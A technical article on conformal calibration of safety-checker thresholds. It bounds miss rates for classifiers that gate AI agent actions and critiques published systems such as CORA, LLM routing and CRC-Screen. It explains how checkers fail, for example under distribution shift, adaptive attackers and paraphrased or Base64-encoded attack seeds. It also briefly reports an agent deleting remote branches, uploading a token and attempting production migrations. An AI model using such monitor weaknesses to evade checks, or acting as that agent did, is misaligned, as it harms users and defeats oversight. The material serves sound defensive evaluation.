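# Conformal calibration of classifier thresholds to control false-negative rates

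## What a threshold does and what a calibrated bound promises

Conformal calibration is a family of statistical methods for choosing a classifier's threshold so that one of its error rates has a proven upper limit. The methods need labelled examples held out from training, and they assume very little about the classifier or the data. In AI safety, they apply naturally to checkers, which are learned classifiers, or language models used as classifiers, whose scores decide whether an input, output or action is allowed. The most important error is usually the false negative, an unsafe case that the checker allows.

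Ordinary software already includes checkers of this kind. An engineering post by Anthropic describes an "auto mode" for its coding agent, Claude Code, in which model-based classifiers approve or block the agent's actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. The post also lists mistakes from the company's internal incident log, in which the agent deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster, and attempted migrations against a production database. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the software would send every tool call through the classifier by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

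### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A checker gives each proposed action a score s, and a higher score means a more suspicious action. The developer picks a threshold t, and the software flags every action with s ≥ t. The table below shows nine proposed actions with invented scores, and what happens to them at three thresholds.

| Proposed action | Truth | Score | t = 0.80 | t = 0.50 | t = 0.30 |
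|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a table in the production database | unsafe | 0.94 | flag | flag | flag |
| Upload an access token to a shared cluster | unsafe | 0.81 | flag | flag | flag |
| Delete a local build folder | safe | 0.66 | pass | flag | flag |
| Delete remote branches the user did not name | unsafe | 0.58 | pass | flag | flag |
| Install a package the project already lists | safe | 0.41 | pass | pass | flag |
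| Switch off a failing security test | unsafe | 0.33 | pass | pass | flag |
| Push to the working branch | safe | 0.27 | pass | pass | pass |
| Edit a source file | safe | 0.12 | pass | pass | pass |
| Run the unit tests | safe | 0.06 | pass | pass | pass |
| **Miss rate** | | | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **False-alarm rate** | | | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of unsafe cases that the checker does not flag. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of safe cases that it does flag. Lowering t can only reduce the miss rate and raise the false-alarm rate. No threshold can bring both rates to zero here without a better checker, because this one scores deleting the build folder, which is safe, higher than two of the unsafe actions.

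Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode, as summarised by the website gu-log (2026), shows the same trade-off. The first stage of the pipeline alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and the full pipeline on 0.4%. But on 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, the miss rate rose from 1.8% with the first stage alone to 5.7% with the full pipeline. The full pipeline also missed 17% of a set of real overeager actions, though this estimate is imprecise because the set held only 52 of them.

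### Why an observed rate is not a bound

All of these percentages are observed rates, calculated from one sample. The developer wants to limit the true miss rate, which is the share of all future unsafe cases from the same source that would score below t.

Suppose a checker misses 5 of 100 held-out unsafe cases. Its true miss rate may well be 5%, but a checker with a true rate of 8% would also miss five or fewer about 18% of the time, so the result is weak evidence against 8%. For yes-or-no errors, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) recommends an exact binomial calculation of the highest true rate still compatible with the count. At 95% confidence, this limit is about 10.2% for 5 misses in 100. For Anthropic's 52 real cases, where 17% means nine misses, it is about 28%.

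A further problem arises if the developer chose t using the same 100 cases, because the threshold then depends on chance variation in that sample. Say she raises t as far as she can while only five of the 100 unsafe scores fall below it. The observed miss rate is then 5% no matter how good the checker is. If she repeated this with fresh samples of 100 independent cases, the true miss rate of her chosen threshold would average 5.9% and would exceed 5% in about 62% of the repetitions (assuming that no two scores tie).

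A calibrated bound corrects for this. It uses a calibration set of n₁ unsafe and n₀ safe labelled cases, which the developer keeps out of training and uses only to choose the threshold. Before seeing their scores, she fixes a target rate α, the largest error rate she will accept. The simpler guarantee is an average guarantee, which says that the miss rate is at most α when averaged over possible calibration sets and new cases. An unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold whose true miss rate is above α. A confidence guarantee limits how often that happens. With probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets, the chosen threshold's true miss rate is at most α. The developer also picks the failure probability δ in advance, and *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives 10% as a representative value.

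### Ranks and exchangeability

A developer can bound the miss rate without knowing how the scores are distributed, because the bound depends only on ranks. Suppose we sort the scores of the n₁ unsafe calibration cases and one new unsafe case from lowest to highest. If no scores tie and nothing sets the new case apart from the others, it has probability 1/(n₁ + 1) of landing in each of the n₁ + 1 places. A developer who sets the threshold at a calibration score of a given rank therefore knows the chance that a new unsafe case will score below it and be missed.

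The same count explains the 5.9% above. With five misses among 100 cases, the threshold can be no higher than the sixth-lowest score. A new case's score can fall in any of 101 positions relative to those 100 scores, and six of those positions are below the threshold, which gives 6/101.

Exchangeability makes all ranks equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Shuffling is a simple way to achieve this. If a team collects every unsafe action that its agent proposed in one month, shuffles the list and calibrates on the first 99, then the hundredth action is exchangeable with those 99.

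Now suppose the team calibrates on that month's actions and then installs a newer agent, whose unsafe actions look more like routine work. The new cases will be concentrated in the low ranks. The calibration calculation gives the same bound as before, but the true miss rate could be anything up to 100%. The assumption that calibration and deployment cases come from the same distribution is therefore the one most worth challenging in any claimed bound, since a violation can't be detected from the calibration scores alone. The assumption doesn't cover the model's training data, which, as Bates and colleagues point out, may come from a different distribution.

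Exchangeability is weaker than independent sampling. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable cases can depend on one another. The shuffled list is an example, because an action that has already come up cannot come up again. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a smaller example with two variables, each either 0 or 1. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) have 1/8 each. Swapping the variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the variables are exchangeable. But they are also dependent, because if the first is 0, the second is three times as likely to be 1 as 0.

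Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee, but the textbook assumes independent draws for the confidence guarantee. If the calibration scores are dependent, their empirical distribution may not approach the true distribution, even when there are many of them.

### What the bound does not depend on

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) defines two terms that recur throughout this literature. A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every distribution of the data, and finite-sample if it holds at every sample size. A developer who fits a bell curve to the unsafe scores and sets t at the curve's fifth percentile has neither kind of guarantee. Her false-negative rate may exceed 5% if the scores don't follow a bell curve. It may also exceed 5% when they do, because she estimated the curve from limited data.

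A distribution-free guarantee still assumes exchangeability, and a finite-sample guarantee can hold and still be useless. With only ten unsafe calibration cases, a new unsafe case has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below all of them. That chance already exceeds a 5% false-negative target, so the only threshold that can guarantee the target is one that flags everything.

The bound also holds for a bad checker. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, consider the extreme case of scores that are random noise. The guarantee still holds, but the output is useless. If a safety checker's scores have nothing to do with safety, a threshold that flags 95% of unsafe actions also flags 95% of safe ones. On 10,000 safe tool calls, that means 9,500 needless stops, compared with about 40 for the pipeline that gu-log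 describes, though that pipeline has a much higher miss rate on real cases. A valid 5% bound on misses is therefore no evidence that the checker is any good. The false-alarm rate at the same threshold shows how good it is, so anyone judging such a bound needs both numbers.

### Where the methods came from

The argument from ranks is older than machine learning. In the 1940s statisticians developed tolerance regions, which contain a stated share of a population with a stated probability. *Conditional predictive inference for stable algorithms* (2018) traces the versions without distributional assumptions back to Wilks (1941, 1942), Wald (1943) and Tukey (1947). Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik created conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999. It outputs a prediction set, which is a set of labels built to contain the true one, so a miss is an unsafe case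 whose set leaves out the label "unsafe". The split version, which calibrates on data kept apart from training, followed in 2002. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) connects it to Wilks's work by treating classical tolerance regions as a special case of conformal predictors. In 2021 Bates and colleagues extended tolerance regions to losses that count some errors as worse than others, provided that the loss shrinks as the prediction set grows. Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues first posted in October 2021, removed that condition by treating each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. Both methods give confidence guarantees. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the average guarantee by generalising split conformal prediction to any bounded loss that moves in one direction with the threshold. The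 newer methods add less for a plain miss, which either happens or does not, because Hulsman shows that conformal risk control then gives the same prediction sets as split conformal prediction.

### The running example

The later calculations use one example. A developer has a checker for a coding agent's actions and a calibration set with n₁ = 99 unsafe actions that reviewers have labelled and nobody used in training. She sets the target rate at α = 5% before looking at any of their scores.

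The example uses 99 unsafe calibration cases because adding one new unsafe action gives 100 ranks, each worth one percentage point, so the five lowest ranks use up exactly the 5% allowance. With 100 cases, the target would fall between two ranks, since five out of 101 is 4.95% and six is 5.94%. The safe actions in the calibration set don't affect where a bound on misses puts the threshold, but the developer needs them to find out how many false alarms that threshold will cause.

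## Deciding which error rate the guarantee must cover

The developer in the running example has set her target at 5%, but she still has to decide whether missed actions should be counted as a share of all unsafe actions, of all the actions the agent proposes, or of the actions that the checker passes. Published guarantees use all three. When unsafe actions are rare, these shares can differ by a factor of a hundred.

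### Three denominators

The table gives each rate as a probability, where s < t means the checker passes the action. The last two columns are for the case where 1% of proposed actions are unsafe.

| Rate | Probability | Checker that never flags | Checker with 5% misses and 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses among unsafe cases (the miss rate) | P(s < t given unsafe) | 100% | 5% |
| Missed harm among all cases | P(unsafe and s < t) | 1% | 0.05% |
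| Unsafe cases among those passed | P(unsafe given s < t) | 1% | 0.056% |

Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe. The working checker misses 5 of them and raises 990 false alarms on the 9,900 safe actions. It therefore passes 8,910 safe actions and 5 unsafe ones, so 0.056% of the actions it passes are unsafe. The checker that never flags anything passes all 100 unsafe actions. Those are 1% of the 10,000 proposed, so it still meets the target "missed harm at most 1% of all actions", and a company with no checker could truthfully claim to meet it too.

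If π is the share of actions that are unsafe, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then missed harm among all cases is πm, and the unsafe share of passed cases is πm / (πm + (1−π)(1−f)). Both depend on π. If half of the actions were unsafe, the same checker would have 2.5% missed harm among all cases, and 5.3% of the cases it passed would be unsafe. A calibration set that a team has deliberately filled with unsafe examples gives wrong estimates of both rates unless the team corrects for the real share of unsafe actions.

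Another problem with the unsafe share of passed cases is that lowering the threshold can raise it. In the nine-action table of the previous section, a threshold of 0.80 passes seven actions, two of them unsafe (29%). Lowering it to 0.65 stops one more action, the deletion of the build folder, which is safe. Two of the six that still pass are unsafe, so the share rises to 33%.

For a safety checker, the miss rate is usually the right one to guarantee, because it measures the protection available when an unsafe action comes up. It also stays the same when unsafe actions become more or less common, provided that they remain the same kinds of action. Given an estimate of π and the false-alarm rate, the developer can calculate the other two rates from the miss rate. Missed harm among all cases gives the expected number of incidents. At a million actions a day, a rate of 0.05% means 500 harmful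 actions get through. The unsafe share of passed cases indicates how far a user can trust an approved action.

### Marginal and class-conditional guarantees

The standard guarantee of conformal prediction is marginal, meaning it averages over safe and unsafe cases together. As *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) points out, this average weights each class by how common it is, so the frequent classes dominate. If 1% of actions are unsafe, a checker that labels everything "safe" is right 99% of the time, so it meets a 95% marginal target while missing every unsafe action.

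Something similar happens on real data. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) applied marginal conformal prediction to four datasets of drug-like molecules, with a coverage target of 90%, and checked how often the prediction set contained the true label for molecules in the rarer class.

| Property predicted | Share in the rarer class | Rarer class covered, marginal | Rarer class covered, calibrated per class |
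|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition of an enzyme (BACE) | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| Crossing the blood-brain barrier | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% |
| Cellular stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% |

Overall coverage on the blood-brain-barrier data was 90.2%, so a team that checked only that figure would have missed the 25.2-point shortfall in the rare class. The common class was 8.1 points above target and had 3.26 times as many molecules, enough to offset a shortfall of about 26 points in the rare class. The last row of the table is imprecise because each test split held only about 28 toxic compounds, but the pattern doesn't depend on that row. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes the same failure in images of skin lesions, where ordinary moles were over-covered and melanoma was under-covered while the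 overall guarantee held.

The remedy is to calibrate on the unsafe cases alone, which gives a class-conditional guarantee, here P(s < t given unsafe) ≤ α. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) credits the general version, which calibrates each class separately, to Vovk's 2012 paper. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows why the developer can discard the safe cases. If the full sequence of calibration and new cases is exchangeable, reordering only the unsafe ones leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The unsafe cases are therefore exchangeable among themselves, so the argument from ranks applies to them.

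Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* to build warning systems for drivers and robots. Their algorithm compares each new situation only with past unsafe ones. A useless checker that flags everything still meets a class-conditional guarantee, but users soon notice the constant false alarms. Under a marginal guarantee, a useless checker can pass without raising any alarms.

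Class-conditional calibration has drawbacks. On the clinical-trial data, the average prediction set grew from 0.99 labels to 1.75. With only two possible labels, that means at least three-quarters of the compounds got both, which leaves them unclassified. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* also warns that splitting the calibration set may leave very few examples per class. This is less of a problem for a checker with two classes, though the developer still needs enough unsafe cases. The guarantee also averages over different kinds of unsafe action, so the error rate for one kind may be well above α unless she adds subgroup guarantees.

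### CORA: harmful actions among all proposed actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard for AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed action. The software executes actions that score at or below a threshold τ and sends the rest to a second model, the Diagnostician, which recommends aborting, reconsidering or asking the user.

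They set τ by conformal risk control. The loss is 1 if an action is both harmful and executed, and 0 otherwise. If k(τ) counts the harmful calibration actions that would be executed at τ, and n counts all calibration actions, they choose the largest τ for which

(k(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Because n includes the safe actions, this bounds the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and executed. With n = 1,075 and α = 5%, the rule allows up to 52 harmful executions in the calibration set. If that set contained 52 or fewer harmful actions, the largest permitted τ would allow every action to be executed.

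Feng and colleagues write that setting α = 0.01 ensures that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". Autonomous actions are the executed ones, but the formula bounds harmful executed actions as a share of all proposals. Dividing that bound by the share of proposals executed gives the corresponding bound for executed actions. At α = 0.01, up to 1.1% of executed actions can be harmful if the agent executes 90% of its proposals, and up to 5% if a cautious safeguard lets it execute only 20%. The claim therefore fails, and the discrepancy grows as the safeguard interrupts more often.

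The reported results are mixed. In one test on 1,075 actions with a 5% budget, the agent executed 89.95% of its proposals, and harmful executions made up 2.42% of all actions. Harmful actions were therefore 2.7% of those executed, so the verbal claim also held on this data. But Feng and colleagues call these actions both a "calibration pool" and a "holdout set", so it is unclear whether the test used fresh data. In a comparison of Diagnostician designs, harmful executions came to 5.67% at the same threshold, which is over budget. This may be because the figure includes actions that the Guardian stopped and the Diagnostician then released. The formula covers only actions at or below the threshold, so it does not limit harm from these released actions.

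Feng and colleagues tested CORA on their own benchmark of 150 harmful phone tasks. Of all steps, 4.37% were harmful with CORA and 3.58% with AutoGLM, an agent without the safeguard. Of executed steps, 5.34% were harmful with CORA and 6.42% with AutoGLM. The choice of denominator therefore determines which system looks safer. CORA executed a much larger share of steps (79.80% against 44.44%), which gave it more chances to do harm. When the researchers added harmless tasks at equal weight, CORA's harmful share of all steps halved to 2.19%, even though it handled the harmful tasks no differently.

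There are three reasons not to rely on these benchmark figures. In three rows of the results for harmful tasks, the harmful share of executed steps is lower than the harmful share of all steps. That is impossible under the paper's definitions, since both shares have the same numerator and the number of executed steps can't exceed the total. Feng and colleagues also highlight a "goal achievement rate", but their appendix defines it as only the share of steps executed, so a checker that never flagged anything would score 100%. Finally, the benchmark tasks came from a different source than the calibration data, so the guarantee, which assumes exchangeability, does not cover them.

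The miss rate is available for another benchmark, MobileRisk, where CORA caught 76.47% of the unsafe cases, a miss rate of 23.5%, and raised false alarms on 53.9% of the safe ones. A "5% risk budget" does not mean that CORA catches 95% of harmful actions.

### LLM routing: failures among the queries passed

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, bound the share of passed cases that are unsafe. To save money, their gate reads each query and sends it either to a cheap language model (Mixtral-8x7B) or to one that costs 24.5 times as much (GPT-4). Queries sent to the cheap model are the passed cases. They count one as unsafe when the cheap model gets the answer wrong and the expensive one gets it right.

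The gate is a logistic regression classifier trained on numerical representations of the query text. Uddin and Bauer used 7,450 school mathematics questions from GSM8K and 14,042 general-knowledge questions from MMLU. They put 55% of each dataset into training and 15% each into calibration, validation and testing. They aim for a confidence guarantee on the failure rate among routed queries, with δ = 10% for both datasets and α = 30% for GSM8K and 20% for MMLU.

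On the test data, the calibrated gate sent 36.7% of GSM8K queries to the cheap model, and 28.0% of those failed. On MMLU it sent 90.3%, and 19.1% failed. Both failure rates are within the 30% target. Uddin and Bauer also tried the lowest threshold that met the target on the validation data, with no allowance for chance. On GSM8K this gave 31.7% failures, which they treat as their key finding. But that figure comes from about 670 routed test queries, so the excess of 1.7 points is less than one standard error, and a single split of the data cannot show that this method misses the target more often than the calibrated one.

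Uddin and Bauer's guarantee also has a gap. They compute an exact binomial limit at each candidate threshold and take the lowest threshold that passes, but this limit is valid only for a threshold fixed in advance, and they choose theirs on the same data. Their guarantee therefore relies on the failure rate falling almost steadily as the gate becomes stricter. They acknowledge that a stricter search would not need this condition.

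Uddin and Bauer's figures also imply that the gate met its target with a miss rate of about 80%. Without a gate, 21.6% of MMLU queries would have been unsafe to route. The gate routed 90.3% of all queries, and 19.1% of those were unsafe, so it passed unsafe queries amounting to 17.2% of the total, out of the 21.6%. The next table gives all three rates for the published results, and most of its entries are calculated from the reported figures.

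| System and data | Misses among unsafe cases | Missed harm among all cases | Unsafe cases among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA on MobileRisk (Feng and colleagues) | 23.5% | 11.8% | 33.8% |
| Routing on GSM8K (Uddin and Bauer) | 29% | 10.3% | 28.0% |
| Routing on MMLU (Uddin and Bauer) | 80% | 17.2% | 19.1% |

An 80% miss rate is tolerable in routing, where the customer mainly cares how often the cheap answer is unsatisfactory, but it would be unacceptable in a checker for destructive commands. The MMLU row has the highest miss rate and the lowest share of unsafe cases among those passed, so a reader can't infer one from the other without knowing how common unsafe cases are.

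### An average or a confidence guarantee

After choosing the rate, the developer has to decide whether the bound should hold on average, which CORA's formula guarantees, or with a specified level of confidence, which Uddin and Bauer aim for.

For the driver-warning system, Luo and colleagues argue that an average guarantee suits individual drivers. Most drivers will face at most one collision, so they care about the chance that the warning fails on that occasion. The guarantee may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, because failures can be correlated, and many warnings may then fail together even though each is unlikely to fail. A confidence guarantee doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that cases are independent.

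Another reason for a company to want confidence is that it usually calibrates once and gives every user the same threshold. Suppose the developer uses her 99 unsafe cases to set a threshold with a 5% average guarantee. If the cases are independent and no scores tie, the threshold's true miss rate follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, according to a result in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The true miss rate then has about a 44% chance of exceeding 5% and about a 9% chance of exceeding 8%.

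According to Luo and colleagues, the average guarantee has the advantage of always holding, while a confidence guarantee can fail with probability δ. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the average already includes the unlucky calibration sets. An average guarantee makes most sense for a team that recalibrates often on fresh data, or for an organisation that runs many separately calibrated checkers, since lucky and unlucky calibration sets then even out. An auditor, an insurer or a developer who ships one threshold to everyone should ask for a confidence guarantee, although it requires a lower threshold from the same data and therefore produces more false alarms.

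### Wording the claim

A claim also has to specify the unit being counted. Feng and colleagues count single steps on a phone, and Uddin and Bauer count queries. An agent's task may contain dozens of steps, so a 5% miss rate per step does not imply a 5% miss rate per task. The population has to be specified too, since "unsafe actions" could mean those that a red team invented or those that a particular agent proposes to real customers.

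The template below is for a confidence guarantee on the miss rate, filled in with the running example and δ = 10%. For an average guarantee, the words after the last comma become "on average over calibration sets and new cases".

> With probability at least [1 − δ = 90%] over the draw of the calibration set, the checker passes at most [α = 5%] of the [unsafe actions that this version of the coding agent proposes to customers], counting [each proposed action once].

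## Gathering unsafe examples from red-teaming and synthetic data

The developer's claim covers the unsafe actions her current agent will propose to customers, so her 99 calibration actions must be exchangeable with those future ones. Each example needs to be realistic, and the set needs the same proportions of easy and hard cases as the future actions, because the threshold depends on the few lowest scores.

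### Why real cases run short

Collecting unsafe examples by labeling a random sample of the agent's actions takes many labels when unsafe actions are rare. If 1 in 100 actions is unsafe, reviewers have to label about 9,900 to find 99. If 1 in 10,000 is unsafe, they have to label about 990,000. Reviewing only the actions an existing checker flags would be faster, but the unsafe actions it misses would never enter the calibration set.

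Companies that make DNA to order face the same shortage of unsafe examples when they screen for dangerous sequences. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) puts hazardous orders at far below 1% and therefore uses a sample in which one protein in three is hazardous. Oversampling doesn't distort a bound on the miss rate, but the extra unsafe cases still have to be collected or generated.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) avoids the shortage of unsafe examples by calibrating on legitimate ones, which are plentiful. This bounds the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, false alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, and the share of bad cases caught fell by 6.3 percentage points.

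### What the substitutes represent

A team that wants to bound the false-negative rate usually has to use unsafe examples from other sources, and each source represents a different population.

| Source | Population it represents | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | Attacks that these testers thought of, in the time they had | Ordinary accidents, and attackers with other skills |
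| Model-generated cases | What one generator writes under one set of instructions | Subtle cases, and those the generator refuses to write |
| Public benchmarks | What the benchmark's builders collected, often for another system | Actions specific to the current agent |
| Past incidents | Harm that got past earlier defences and that somebody reported | Harm that those defences stopped or nobody noticed |

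Past incidents are probably the closest match to the unsafe actions a checker must catch when a coding agent mostly does harm by mistake. Red-team prompts suit a checker meant to stop deliberate attackers.

Leaving one source out of training shows how much the source matters. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this for classifiers of malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a classifier can do well on a random split just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Testing on a dataset absent from training removes that shortcut. The study also merges two datasets that share system prompts, because training on one and testing on the other would not be a fair test.

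### Near-copies of one seed

Red teams often write multiple prompts by varying a single attack idea, called a seed. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, uses 72 attack texts made from 12 seeds. Each seed appears in its original form, as a paraphrase, in a new format, with its clauses reordered, as an indirect quotation and in Base64 encoding.

Suppose the developer has 300 prompts, ten from each of 30 seeds, and, in the extreme case, the checker gives all ten versions of a seed the same score. If the 300 cases were independent, she could meet a 5% target by setting the threshold at the 15th-lowest score, because 15/301 is just under 5%. But the lowest-scoring seed fills ranks 1 to 10 and the next fills ranks 11 to 20, so the 15th-lowest score belongs to the second-lowest seed. An attack from a new seed is equally likely to land in any of 31 positions relative to the 30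 old seeds, and two of those positions are below the threshold. The average miss rate is therefore 2/31, or about 6.5%.

The spread in the miss rate is a bigger problem than its average. With 300 independent cases, fewer than one calibration set in 1,000 would give a true miss rate above 10%, compared with 18% of sets built from 30 seeds. Uneven numbers of prompts per seed also raise the average. If one seed supplied 155 prompts and the other 29 supplied five each, the average miss rate would be 9.4%, assuming the number of versions is unrelated to the score. These effects are usually smaller in practice because real versions of a seed don't all score the same.

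Xiao's data on false alarms illustrate the size of the effect in practice. A checker that looks for copied text flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, or 36.5%. If the replies were independent, the 95% interval would be about 30% to 43%. But they came from only 24 request templates, and when Xiao resampled whole templates, the interval was 21.9% to 51.6%. It was wider partly because the resampling also let the mix of tasks vary.

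The calibration also failed on new templates. Xiao set a threshold that allowed at most three false alarms among 192 calibration replies, which should have kept the average false-alarm rate on exchangeable replies to about 2%. On 24 new templates, the rate was 7.8% for one language model's replies and 35.9% for another's. These rates were measured on safe cases, but a bound on misses can fail in the same way.

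The remedy is to treat each seed as one case when calibrating. The simplest way is to pick one prompt at random from each seed, which leaves 30 cases. At a 5% target, the threshold is the lowest of the 30 scores, and a random prompt from a new seed has a 1 in 31 chance (3.2%) of getting past the classifier.

That throws away 270 prompts. Conformal risk control can use all of them if the loss for each seed is the share of its versions that the checker misses, so that a seed with three misses in ten counts as 0.3. The developer picks the highest threshold for which

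(sum of the 30 losses + 1) / 31 ≤ 5%.

The losses may therefore add up to 0.55, which allows five missed prompts out of 300. The calculation that ignored seeds allowed 14.

If she expects attackers to try every version of an idea, she can take the lowest score from each seed instead. The threshold is then the lowest of all 300 scores, and the chance that any of the ten versions of a new seed gets through is at most 1 in 31.

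All three versions assume that future attacks resemble new seeds from the same process. The developer also has to decide what counts as a seed. If several seeds share a template or an author, treating them as one group is safer, but it leaves fewer groups, and n groups can't support a target below 1/(n + 1). She also has to keep all versions of a seed together when she divides data between training and calibration, because a checker trained on nine versions will probably recognise the tenth.

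### Cases that are too hard, too easy or mislabelled

Red teams often save only the prompts that beat an older checker. Calibrating on these hard cases errs on the side of caution if the new checker has the same weaknesses as the old one, but it can underestimate the miss rate if the developer has fixed them. Suppose the old checker caught 90% of unsafe cases and the team saved the 10% it missed. The developer trains a new checker on similar failures and calibrates it on the saved cases, where it misses 5%. If it misses 8% of the cases that the old checker caught, its overall miss rate is 7.7%. Calibrating on incident logs can cause the same problem.

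Synthetic cases often err in the other direction, because a generator is likely to produce typical examples. In *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025) calibrated an image classifier on pictures from a generative model, aiming for prediction sets that missed the true class 5% of the time. For Siberian huskies, the sets missed it 40% of the time. The pictures looked good, so inspecting a sample would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic's auto mode likewise missed a smaller share of synthetic cases than of real ones, though the two sets involved different kinds of action.

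Wrong labels can move the threshold either way. If three of the developer's 99 "unsafe" actions are really safe and score below all the others, the fifth-lowest score is the second-lowest of the 96 truly unsafe actions. The average miss rate is then 2/97, or 2.1%, but there are more false alarms. The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the sample held 104 unsafe actions, and reviewers labeled the five subtlest as safe. If the checker also scores those five lowest, the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the remaining 99 is really the tenth-lowest of 104, and the average miss rate is 10/105, or 9.5%. Reviewers should label without seeing the scores, but this doesn't help when they mislabel the same subtle cases that the checker scores low.

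Some disagreements about labels come from different definitions of "unsafe". Xiao passed each attack text through a chain of three AI agents and counted it as functional only if the first agent's output led both later agents to carry out the planted instruction. By that test, 19 of the 72 texts worked on one model and none worked on the other. A team that labels every attempted attack as unsafe measures the miss rate for attempts, which may differ a lot from the miss rate for attacks that work.

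### Attackers who adapt

A person who can see whether the checker blocked a prompt can change it and try again. If each try had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 tries would get through 64% of the time. Tries at one idea are near-copies of each other, so the real figure is likely to be lower for a clumsy attacker, but it could be much higher for one who learns from each refusal.

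When attackers adapt to the checker, the population of unsafe inputs depends on the threshold, so a set gathered before deployment cannot be exchangeable with attacks that people design afterwards. Red-teaming the finished checker helps, but the results apply only to attackers with the same skill, access and patience as the testers.

Changes by the developer cause a milder form of the same problem. *ConformalGuard* advises rescoring and recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt. If the developer changes the coding agent, they need new unsafe examples as well as new scores.

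### CRC-Screen and unfamiliar toxins

Hasan's CRC-Screen is a test of what happens when the unsafe cases come from a family absent from both training and calibration. The unsafe cases are 200 proteins that UniProt, a public database, tags with the keyword "Toxin", and the safe cases are 400 other proteins. The checker combines three signals:

- how closely the protein's sequence resembles known toxins
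- a hazard score from five language models that read the protein's written description
- how closely that description resembles those of known toxins

Hasan held out ten biological families in turn, including pit vipers, cone snails and tarantulas. Each time, he split the remaining proteins 70/30 between training and calibration, then used conformal risk control to set the threshold for a 5% target. The calibration sets contained 51 to 58 toxins.

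Two of the signals rely on a reference set of known toxins. If the held-out family stayed in that set, its members would score highly because they resemble one another. Hasan therefore rebuilt the reference set for each held-out family, using only training toxins.

With all three signals, the checker missed none of the 138 toxins in the ten held-out families and raised one false alarm, on a protein in the sea anemone test. The table gives averages over the ten families for different combinations of signals.

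| Signals | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence similarity alone | 0% | 100% |
| Language models alone | 0% | 1.75% |
| Description similarity alone | 0.45% | 6.85% |
| Language models and description similarity | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0.5% |

In the first row, sequence similarity could not separate toxins from harmless proteins once the family was new, so calibration lowered the threshold until it flagged everything. The failure was useful because the high false-alarm rate made the weakness obvious.

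The zero miss rates are weaker evidence than a sample of 138 toxins suggests, because the toxins come from only ten families. If the toxins were independent, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be 2.1%. If each family is treated as one observation, zero failures in ten gives a 95% upper limit of 26% on the share of new families containing a miss. All ten are families of venomous animals, so the test also doesn't cover other kinds of toxins, such as bacterial ones.

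The descriptions may also leak the label. They include the UniProt keywords, one of which is the label, and the prompt requires a score of 0.5 or more for anything explicitly annotated as a toxin. Hasan does not report removing that keyword. A customer who wanted to make a toxin would probably not annotate the order as one, and Hasan treats such adversarial descriptions as out of scope.

The guaranteed ceiling is also much higher than the measured rates. Holding out a family breaks exchangeability, so Hasan adds the total variation distance between the calibration and test score distributions to the 5% target. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The resulting ceilings run from 24% to 49%. Hasan estimates the distance from histograms and warns that the estimate is rough and may be too low. It also requires scores from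 the new family, so nobody can calculate it before that family appears.

In CRC-Screen, the calibration toxins come largely from the same families as the training toxins, so they may score higher than toxins from a new family would. A more direct approach would be to calibrate by family, keeping whole families out of training and treating each as one case. With ten such families, the target false-negative rate could be no lower than 1/11, or 9.1%.

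### A few real cases and many synthetic ones

If a team pooled 15 real unsafe cases with 1,000 synthetic ones, the synthetic cases would almost entirely determine the threshold, and the calibration would not limit the miss rate on real cases. The 15 real cases alone can't support a target miss rate below 1/16, or 6.25%, so the checker would have to flag everything to meet a 5% target.

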